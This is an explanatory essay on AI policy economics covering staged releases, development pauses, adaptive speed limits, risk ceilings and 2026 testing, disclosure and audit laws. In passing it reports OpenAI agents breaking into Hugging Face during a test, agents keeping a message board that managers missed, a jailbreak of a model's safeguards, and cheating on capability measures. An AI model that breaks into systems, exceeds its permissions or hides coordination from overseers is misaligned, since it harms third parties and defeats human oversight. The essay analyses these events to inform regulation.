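The developers who release first may tend to be overconfident, even if developers are unbiased on average. Suppose five companies could each release a dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of mistakenly judging its model safe. If they make mistakes independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will release its model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". It limits what a voluntary scheme like Glasswing can achieve, since one company's caution doesn't stop a more optimistic rival.

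### Whose beliefs should count

The two-stage rule is best partly because Guerreiro and colleagues chose to judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right that the chance of harm is 2%, a full launch in both periods is worth 84 to society, while the trial is worth only about 20.

The standard of ex ante efficiency doesn't settle the matter either, because it measures each person's expected gain by his own beliefs. Suppose two traders disagree about interest rates and each pays a broker 1 to place a bet with the other. Both expect to gain, so the bet looks efficient. But the bet only moves money between them, so together they are certain to be 2 poorer after paying the broker.

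Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a test for such cases in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (2014). They evaluate an outcome by applying one set of beliefs to everybody, then repeat this with every other reasonable set, including all weighted averages of the parties' beliefs. The outcome is inefficient if it is worse than an alternative under every set. By this criterion, the bet is wasteful whoever is right about interest rates.

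The regulator in the example thinks that the chance of harm is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, and the firm is sure that it is 2%. They would value the policies as follows:

| Policy | Value to society, by the regulator's beliefs | Value to society, by the firm's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Full launch in both periods | −60 | 84 |
| Trial with 12% of customers, then a decision | 3.7 | 19.8 |

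The trial is better than a ban under both sets of beliefs and every average of the two, so a regulator can reject a ban in favour of a trial without deciding who is right. But the criterion can't rank the trial against a full launch, because which is better depends on whose beliefs are closer to the truth. Roughly the same difficulty arose in June, when Anthropic wanted Fable to stay on sale and officials did not. If the two sides hold extreme enough beliefs, the criterion will rank hardly any policies.

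### What a small trial can miss

A trial can also mislead people who agree about everything. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to use a model for a serious crime. A trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users would probably include no such user, but a release to 200 million people would include about 2,000. The model of Guerreiro and colleagues can represent this by setting *κ* close to the whole population, so that small trials rarely produce information. A regulator who didn't know *κ* was so high might interpret a trial without incidents as good news.

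Choosing users carefully makes a trial safer but less informative. Anthropic picked Glasswing's partners because it trusted them, so their behaviour revealed little about what criminals would do with the model. The partners also weren't using Fable's public safeguards, so two months of Glasswing did not test them. Amazon's researchers reported their jailbreak within three days of the public release. Anthropic had planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, which is a sensible precaution, but attackers have less reason to break the safeguards on a weaker model.

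Some harms also grow faster than the number of users, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm is proportional to it. A maintainer who receives five good reports of flaws can fix them all, but one who receives 500 may fall so far behind that attackers find the flaws first. Glasswing did reveal this problem, since a few dozen organisations with Mythos could produce far more reports than maintainers could handle. This kind of problem would have been harder to notice with a product that did little harm per user until millions of people had it.

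The households in the model are identical, so the regulator must finally approve the software for everybody or for nobody. Real customers differ, and in October 2026 Anthropic introduced three levels of access to its models' cybersecurity abilities, which security professionals can apply for. If the company can tell defenders from attackers, this is better than either a full release or a withdrawal, because it keeps most of the benefit and avoids much of the harm. The June order instead restricted access by nationality, which kept the models from foreign defenders as well as foreign attackers and would not have stopped American attackers from using them.

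## Proposals to slow development until more is known

A restricted release limits who can use a model that already exists. Some researchers and companies want to go further and delay the building of more capable models, to give people time to learn about the dangers or reduce them. Even a delay that works postpones the benefits for everyone. Whether it is worthwhile depends mainly on what people would learn while they waited, and on whether they could undo a mistake if they went ahead.

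### From the 2023 pause letter to Anthropic's delay

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the labs and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The labs did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

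In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) judge in hindsight that the 2023 letter was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. They wrote this in early June, about a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In any case, hindsight can't settle whether the signatories were right at the time.

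In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, which then help to build theirs. They asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, support building that ability and favour steps that would have little downside if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

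In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree to limit unchecked progress, and governments to seek wider agreement. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk supported him, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic and xAI were raising money to build more capable models.

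In August, after the break-in, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. In September, it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. The company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety and security projects. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with their progress by January, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays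 next AI model for safety work*. Customers still had new models to use, since Anthropic had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Amodei also wants Congress to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a successor. Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day wait.

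Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He argues that authoritarian states might build the technology first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei does not explain who would restrain the regulator, and argues that rules only large companies can afford would protect those companies from competitors.

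In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. A worldwide agreement would remove Amodei's worry about rivals, so his answer would show whether his other two reasons are enough for him to oppose a pause.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose using a new technology yields a benefit of 60 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance it is dangerous, in which case it causes harm of 450 in each period of use. The expected harm is 45 a period, so each period of use is worth 15 on average. If nobody can withdraw the technology after launch, launching it now is worth 30.

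Now suppose that people will learn of any danger by the second period whether or not anybody uses the technology. Those who wait give up the first period's benefits, but they can then decide not to launch if the technology is dangerous. They have a 90% chance of gaining 60, so waiting is worth 54.

A launch that people can reverse is better still if the first period of use reveals any danger. It is worth an average of 15 in the first period and 54 in the second, for a total of 69. A reversible pilot at one-tenth scale is worth only 1.5 in the first period, so its total is 55.5 if it reveals the danger just as reliably.

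| Policy | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, with no way back | 120 | −780 | 30 |
| Wait, then launch if safe | 60 | 0 | 54 |
| Launch now, withdraw if dangerous | 120 | −390 | 69 |
| Pilot at one-tenth scale, then decide | 66 | −39 | 55.5 |

The ranking depends on the chance of danger. A period of use breaks even when that chance is about 13%. At 20%, the first period of a full launch loses 30 on average, so the reversible launch is worth only 18, compared with 45 for the pilot and 48 for waiting.

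The pilot also has to be informative. If a pilot with a tenth of the customers has only a 10% chance of revealing the danger, it is worth about 20, less than an irreversible launch.

A delay can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything, as long as someone uses the time to make the technology safer. If a period of safety work cuts the chance of danger from 10% to 2%, launching irreversibly in the second period is worth 51, compared with 30 for launching now. Anthropic's delay is mostly of this kind, since the company is using it to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend).

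### Why Acemoglu and Lensman favour delay and Gans does not

Economists disagree about whether to slow AI down, partly because they make different assumptions about how people learn about its harms. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about possible harms over time, regardless of how much it uses the technology, and that it may be unable to reverse adoption. Under these assumptions, early use is risky and teaches society nothing, so society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as it becomes more confident. Waiting is also better in the example, where it is worth 54 and an irreversible launch is worth 30.

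Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. In their model, firms adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines the case where people can discover AI's harms only by using it. In its two-period model, a planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals that share, rising from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption. If no harm appears, the planner becomes more confident that AI is safe.

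If the planner can reverse adoption, the best choice is either to launch fully or not at all. In the example, a full launch is worth 69, while waiting is worth only 15 because the planner learns nothing before the second period. A full launch can be right even when the first period has an expected loss. At a 15% chance of danger, that loss is 7.5, but the information gained makes the second period worth 51. The planner should keep the technology off the market only if the chance of danger is above about 23.5%.

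If adoption is irreversible, the planner has to weigh learning against the risk of being stuck with a mistake. At a 10% chance of danger, the best policy is to launch to about 69% of customers, which is worth 33.7, compared with 30 for a full launch. The partial launch is worth more because the planner can still protect the other 31% if the danger appears. At a 15% chance, a planner who couldn't learn would never launch, but one who learns from use would launch to about 44% of customers, for an average gain of 3.6.

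Gans compares first-period adoption with what the planner would choose if no learning were possible:

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, usually faster for a pessimist |
| By waiting or laboratory study | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning anything more. Gans doesn't claim that Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning is wrong, since their case for delay appears in the bottom right of the table, but he doubts that their assumption about learning fits most of the harms people worry about. A laboratory can test a drug, but it cannot easily show how AI will affect jobs, schooling or misinformation, because those effects depend on how millions of people respond. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential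 harms from artificial intelligence* summarises his view as being that the case for a pause rests on learning during it.

His argument is weaker for harms that take years to appear. In the model, a full launch that causes no visible damage in the first period proves that AI is safe. If the damage could stay hidden for longer, the planner would learn less from early use and might gain false confidence.

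The objection that delay stops people from learning through use applies better to delays in selling AI than to delays in developing it. Anthropic can put off training its next model while customers continue to use the current ones. Amodei calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and if he is right, researchers will learn a lot by studying them. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Amodei proposes waiting after a model is trained before using it to help build its successor, which gives researchers a chance to study the particular model they are worried about.

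### Why irreversibility alone is not a market failure

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered wild land that people may be unable to restore once it is developed. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, they should count the lost chance to use that knowledge against developing it now, even if they don't mind risk.

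In the example, the knowledge is worth 39 because it lets someone who has waited avoid a 10% chance of losing 390. Waiting is therefore better than launching now by 24, though it would be worse by 15 without the knowledge.

But a private owner can do this calculation too. If he receives the 60 a period and pays for all the harm, his gains and losses are the same as society's, so he waits. A regulator who knows no more than he does can't improve on his decision. Firms often postpone decisions such as building a factory or replacing a computer system because they are hard to reverse, even when no law requires the delay.

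The market fails when the harm falls on somebody else. An owner who bears none of it gains 120 by launching now and at most 60 by waiting. An owner who bears half expects to gain 75 by launching now (120 less 45) and 54 by waiting, so he launches too. In this example, he must bear more than about 73% of the harm before he will wait. Liability could make him bear that much if he could pay the damages.

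### Races between companies and countries

Even an owner who bears all the harm from a technology may launch it too early if a rival could take the market while he waits. Suppose launching now is worth 30 to him, and waiting is worth 54 if he keeps the market and nothing if he loses it. He does better on average by launching now if the chance of losing the market is above 44%. His losing the market is not the same loss to society, because customers can get the technology from the rival instead.

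Suppose two such firms compete. If both wait, they share the market and gain 27 each. If one launches alone, it gains 30 and the other gets nothing. If both launch, they gain 15 each. Each firm does better by launching, whatever the other does, so both launch and gain 15 each instead of 27. A regulator could make both better off by requiring them to wait, even though she knows no more about the technology than they do.

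The firms could also agree without a regulator to wait, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. Officials should be careful about giving this support, since companies might want to delay new products to protect the profits from their old ones.

A race between countries is harder to stop because no regulator stands above them. It can also be worse, because a country that waits may still suffer from its rival's mistakes. Suppose that the first country to launch takes the whole market, but any harm falls equally on both. The average result for each country is:

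| This country's choice | The other waits | The other launches |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 27 | −45 |
| Launch | 75 | 15 |

Each country is again better off launching, and by a much larger margin than the firms were. If one country passes a law that makes its companies wait and the other launches, the first country loses 45. An agreement that both could verify would give each 27.

These figures are based on the assumption that any delay loses the market, which is too pessimistic for a country with a long lead. Mathur reports Amodei's view that US models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, while the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If so, a six-week delay would be a much bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than for the United States. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so it does not seem to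 have slowed down. Amodei also wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, which would lengthen the American lead and allow longer delays.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between AI teams that can move faster by taking less care. In the model, the danger rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about their own and each other's abilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. Publishing test results could therefore make a race more dangerous, and comparing the results' price with their value to customers would miss this risk.

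### Speed limits that adapt to news

Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a rule that works well even if the regulator doesn't know what a company will learn or how much it cares about harm. In their model, a technology is either good or dangerous, and people learn which by using it and as time passes. The company decides how far to scale it up in each period and can never scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and, compared with society, gains disproportionately from success or suffers less from harm.

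The regulator first works out how she would scale up the technology if she controlled it and had only her own information. She then uses that plan as a cap on what the company may do. The company can stay below the cap without paying anything but can't exceed it. The cap changes as the regulator receives news, which is why Koh and Sanguanmoo call it an adaptive speed limit.

If the danger will become known over time even without use, and a launch can't be reversed, the regulator in the example allows no customers in the first period. In the second, it lifts the cap if the technology is safe and keeps it at zero if it isn't. If the danger can be discovered only through use, the regulator allows 69% of customers in the first period and, if no danger has appeared, all of them in the second.

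They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee. If the company reaches the cap, society gets what the regulator would have achieved by running the technology herself. If the company stays below the cap, it must have a reason to be careful, and because it is less cautious than society, that reason would have been good enough for society too. The regulator therefore never does worse than she would have done herself. No rule can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing that she doesn't.

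The guarantee can lead to a large loss if the company knows more than the regulator. A company that already knows its technology is safe still has to wait for the second period, and society loses 60. A regulator who could trust well-informed companies to be careful might get a better average result by not restricting them, but she would do badly if she trusted a careless one.

The rule is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has a reason to replace it later. This matters because companies may ignore a threat that they don't expect her to carry out. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, no other time-consistent rule gives the same worst-case guarantee. By contrast, if researchers had found convincing evidence of safety one month into the 2023 letter's minimum six-month pause, there would have been pressure to end it early.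 Amodei's promise to extend Anthropic's delay is closer to an adaptive limit, though the company sets its own limit.

Like the limit on the size of a trial, the cap works only as well as the regulator estimates the danger, the benefits and the speed of learning. In the example with irreversible launches, waiting is better than launching if the chance of danger is above about 7%. If the true chance is 10% but she thinks it is 5%, she will allow an immediate launch, and the cap won't delay it. The rule therefore protects society from her ignorance about the company but not from her mistakes about the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them.

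A regulator has to decide what to measure. Customers are easy to count, but counting them would miss a model that a company uses only internally. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so it falls as models improve. It may be a steadier measure than METR's time horizon, which depends on how METR counts cheating. But the regulator would still need to know how a given fall in perplexity affects the danger a model poses.

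### Promising both safety and speed

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) examines when a regulator can guarantee both that development will stay safe and that it won't fall too far behind a rival's. He sets a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and a deadline that lets no milestone arrive more than 12 months late.

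Whether both are possible depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured. Gan takes his starting figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its worked example, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down.

With no safety research, the most advanced model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Bringing it under the ceiling means halving the danger about 5.8 times. If a lab puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months before the deadline (18 plus 12). If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

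That calculation leaves no computing power for building better models, so 57% is not enough in practice. Gan describes a policy that works at 69% or more. The lab spends a year on safety research alone, during which its computing power grows fourfold. It then develops its models at the original pace, which now takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and uses the rest for safety research. Gan does not resolve whether some other policy could keep both promises between 57% and 69%.

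At 69%, this policy cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, but customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Many people would not consider it safe to run an 8% chance of losing control of AI, even though the regulator has kept both promises.

Gan's model also shows why slowing down isn't automatically safer. He separates the danger of running a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on the size of the step, not how long it takes. A lab that slows down without doing more safety research spends more months running models that might already be dangerous.

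The specific figures deserve little confidence. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's view that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which he treats as the effect of a 12-month pause. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of catastrophic risk of only 5% to 10%. Gan finds that a lower risk leaves the 57% and 69% unchanged, but this is because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling were fixed, a lower risk would make it easier to stay under. He also assumes that labs obey the rules, and he represents the rival only by the deadline, so the model cannot show whether a slowdown would lead the rival to speed up or slow down too.

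### Worst cases and averages

In the two-period example, the reversible launch has the best average result, 69. Someone who wants to minimize the loss if the technology is dangerous will wait instead, because waiting loses nothing, while the pilot loses 39 and the reversible launch loses 390.

Looking only at the worst case ignores how likely it is. The cautious person would still wait if the chance of danger were one in a million, giving up nearly 60 to avoid a loss that almost certainly won't happen. He also has to decide which worst cases to count, since waiting could end badly too if a rival launches a more dangerous version in the meantime.

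In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that drastic policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies such as electricity. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

Koh and Sanguanmoo avoid part of this problem because they consider the worst case only for what the company knows and wants. Their regulator still uses the odds that the technology is dangerous. Li Gan considers the worst case only for the productivity of safety research, and finds that the regulator must be able to rule out very low productivity. If safety research might be almost useless, the regulator can't guarantee any limit on danger that is lower than the danger of the unprotected final model.

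Averages depend on odds that may be unknown, a problem that is worst for rare disasters. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 60 but might cause 1,000,000 of harm. If the chance of that harm is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is 100 and nobody should use the technology. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is 10 and everybody should use it. Evidence about a new technology is unlikely to distinguish between those two chances. Averages are also less useful when a single disaster could prevent people from ever enjoying the later gains.

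Making a launch reversible looks good on either approach. It raises the launch's average value from 30 to 69 if use reveals the danger, and halves the loss if the technology turns out to be dangerous. Even if people could learn of the danger by waiting instead, reversibility would still be worth up to 15. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but it can't withdraw a copy that somebody has stolen. Anthropic is using part of its delay to make its next model harder to steal.

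## Laws that require testing, disclosure and audits

Slowing AI down is most useful when people learn something in the meantime. Governments can also try to speed up that learning by requiring AI developers to test their models or publish what they know. Three American states and the European Union have passed such laws, and in November 2026 California officials and members of Congress proposed stricter ones.

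These laws mostly require developers to disclose what they know to officials or the public. Such disclosure reveals little when the developers don't know what their systems can do either.

### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, and the first to make them hire outside auditors.

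Most of the act applies only to the largest companies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that for those provisions to apply, a company must have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must also have had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026).

Each of these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and update it every year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the plan must cover cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the dangers of using the models inside the company, among other things. The company must also publish a report before it releases a new or substantially changed model. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) reports that a company has 72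 hours to tell the state about a serious safety incident, or 24 if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act's whistleblower protection and disclosures to the state start on 1 January 2027, and its frameworks and annual audits start on 1 January 2028. The company must publish a redacted version of each audit report and keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

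The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act. If the company's framework requires a test of hacking ability before every release, she can find out whether the company ran it. She doesn't seem to have a duty to look for dangers that the framework doesn't cover.

This audit is the main thing Illinois adds to the earlier laws, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Those laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

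| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2027, audits from 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Tests | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Evaluation compulsory for the most powerful models |
| Outside audit | Every year | No | No | Not in the Act itself |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |

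The EU comes closest to a duty to test. Developers of the most powerful class of models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The EU presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. But developers still choose many of the details of their tests.

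### Which duties produce anything new

The effect of a duty to disclose depends on what the developer already knows. Take the earlier example of a project that endangers outsiders. The project is worth 60 to the firm, and there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous and would do 900 of harm if launched. If the firm knows whether the project is dangerous, and officials can stop a dangerous launch, a duty to disclose raises the average value to society from −30 to 54. The duty achieves nothing if the firm doesn't know.

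Publishing a framework or a test result therefore only tells everyone else what the firm already knows. Whistleblower protection also helps people outside the firm learn what it knows, including when managers would rather keep it inside the company. Each incident report shares what one firm knows, but a collection of reports can reveal something that nobody knew. A fault that causes one accident per developer every ten years will look like bad luck to each developer. An official who hears from twenty developers will see about two of these accidents a year, and may notice what they have in common.

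Audits fall in between. Most of what an auditor finds will be in the company's own records, but managers don't know everything in those records. When OpenAI's leaders handled a security failure on 5 July, they either didn't know about or didn't understand the agents' message board that one of the company's teams had noticed in May. An auditor might have connected the message board to the security failure.

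### Why a firm may prefer not to know

Suppose a test costing 25 would reveal for certain whether the project is dangerous. A firm that tests, and stops if it finds danger, will launch nine times out of ten. Society gains 54 on average from those launches, or 29 after paying for the test, compared with zero from a ban and a loss of 30 from an untested launch.

Whether the firm runs the test depends on what it would have to pay for an accident. A firm that owes outsiders nothing gains 60 by launching untested and 29 by testing first, so it skips the test. A firm that pays for all the harm would lose 30 by launching untested, so it runs the test. A firm that can pay only 300 gains 30 by launching untested and 29 by testing first, so it also skips the test. This firm would run the test if it cost 23, so a small subsidy would be enough to change its decision.

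The firm that owes nothing would refuse even a free test if a bad result required it to stop, because its average gain would fall from 60 to 54. Economists and lawyers call it deliberate ignorance, or sometimes strategic ignorance, when a firm avoids information because of what other people could do with it.

A duty to test solves this problem only if somebody can act on the result. For a firm that owes outsiders nothing, the possible rules compare like this:

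| Rule | What the firm does | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launches untested | −30 |
| It must disclose any test results | Launches untested | −30 |
| It must test, but may launch anyway | Tests and launches | −55 |
| It must test, and officials can stop a dangerous launch | Tests, then launches if safe | 29 |
| Ban | Nothing | 0 |

The third rule is the worst because the test costs 25 and changes nothing. The rule would do better if outsiders could read the result and protect themselves, as businesses can when they learn that a new model can break into networks.

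### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A disclosure duty can also discourage a firm from running a test it would otherwise have run. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed this in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). Their argument applies to the tool from the base example, which is worth 100, costs 40 to make and has a 10% chance of doing its buyer 300 of harm. Suppose a test costing 25 would show whether the tool is harmful.

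If the law doesn't require disclosure, buyers can't tell whether a silent seller never ran the test or is hiding a bad result. If they trusted a silent seller and paid 70, he would gain 30 without testing, but he could gain 32 on average by testing, charging 100 if the tool passed and keeping quiet if it failed. Buyers therefore don't trust silence, so the seller has to test to make a sale, and he gains 29.

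Now suppose the law requires him to publish the result of any test he runs. If he obeys the law, his silence proves that he hasn't tested, so buyers will pay 70. He gains 30 without the test and 29 with it, so he stops testing.

In this example nothing is lost when the seller stops testing, because a perfect test is worth only 24 to the buyer and seller together. But the seller would also have stopped if other firms could have used the result, and then the rule might have done real damage.

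A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell examined a similar problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). When firms are not liable for harm, mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information they have but gives them less reason to acquire it. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that finds a risk can keep quiet, and buyers may assume it never looked. Either rule can be better, depending on which effect is larger. Polinsky and Shavell found the same under negligence. Under strict liability the disclosure rule makes no difference, since buyers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk.

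Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical in the United States had to hand over any test data it had, but it didn't have to run tests. The Government Accountability Office reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that only about 15% of the notices companies submitted for new chemicals included health or safety test data. The Environmental Protection Agency could order tests, but it first had to find that a chemical might be dangerous or that many people would be exposed to it, which was hard to show without data. In about 25 years, it required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market. Companies may have skipped tests simply to save money, but the law did little to make them test. Congress made it easier to order tests in 2016.

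So far, AI developers have tested their models constantly and published many of the results, partly because customers want to know what a model can do. They have less commercial reason to test for harm to people who aren't their customers. For example, OpenAI built its test of whether models do things they aren't permitted to do only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### The proposals of November 2026

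*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and use their models. The state would also have the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. Licensed private organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

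Some of the other recommendations would only require developers to share more information, or share it sooner. Developers would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Alondra Nelson, who accuses AI companies of cultivating ignorance, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report.

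None of this is law yet, and legislators could not propose bills before 7 December. But in September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that prepare for it. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The state has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating the verification organisations, according to CalMatters, though Newsom has ordered his agencies to move faster.

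In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, one of several competing bills in Congress. It included a clause that would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, but that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

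On the same day, three other members of Congress published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, says the bill also has outsiders check the companies' work. The sponsors had not yet published the bill itself.

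Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require developers to test their models for serious risks and let registered outsiders review the models regularly, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei goes further and proposes letting the government block models that fail independent tests.

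The AI Kill Switch Act shows how easily a narrow definition can exempt incidents from a reporting requirement. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began during a test, and most of the damage came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the bill might not have covered it.

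Democrats will control both houses from January, but President Trump opposes binding rules and could veto them. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat agreed, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches, none of which requires testing, might attract that many votes.

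### The case against intervening

A regulator who has to choose a test may know no more about the danger than the developer does. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar problem in a markup of *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal rules that it said relied on evaluation methods, measures of recursive self-improvement and certified assessors that did not exist yet. Requiring a poor test can be worse than doing nothing. In the example, a test that costs 25 has to catch at least 30% of dangerous projects to be better than launching untested, and about two thirds for testing and launching to be better than a ban. Nobody knows whether today's tests of rare dangers reach either figure, and people may trust a project too much because it passed a bad test.

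Rules also last longer than the knowledge behind them. If a legislature had written METR's coding tasks into law in 2025, then a year later the law would have required a test that METR itself considered unreliable for the strongest models. A threshold for computing power that picks out the most dangerous models today may miss a smaller, more capable model in two years. Auditors and compliance lawyers who make their living from a rule also have a reason to defend it.

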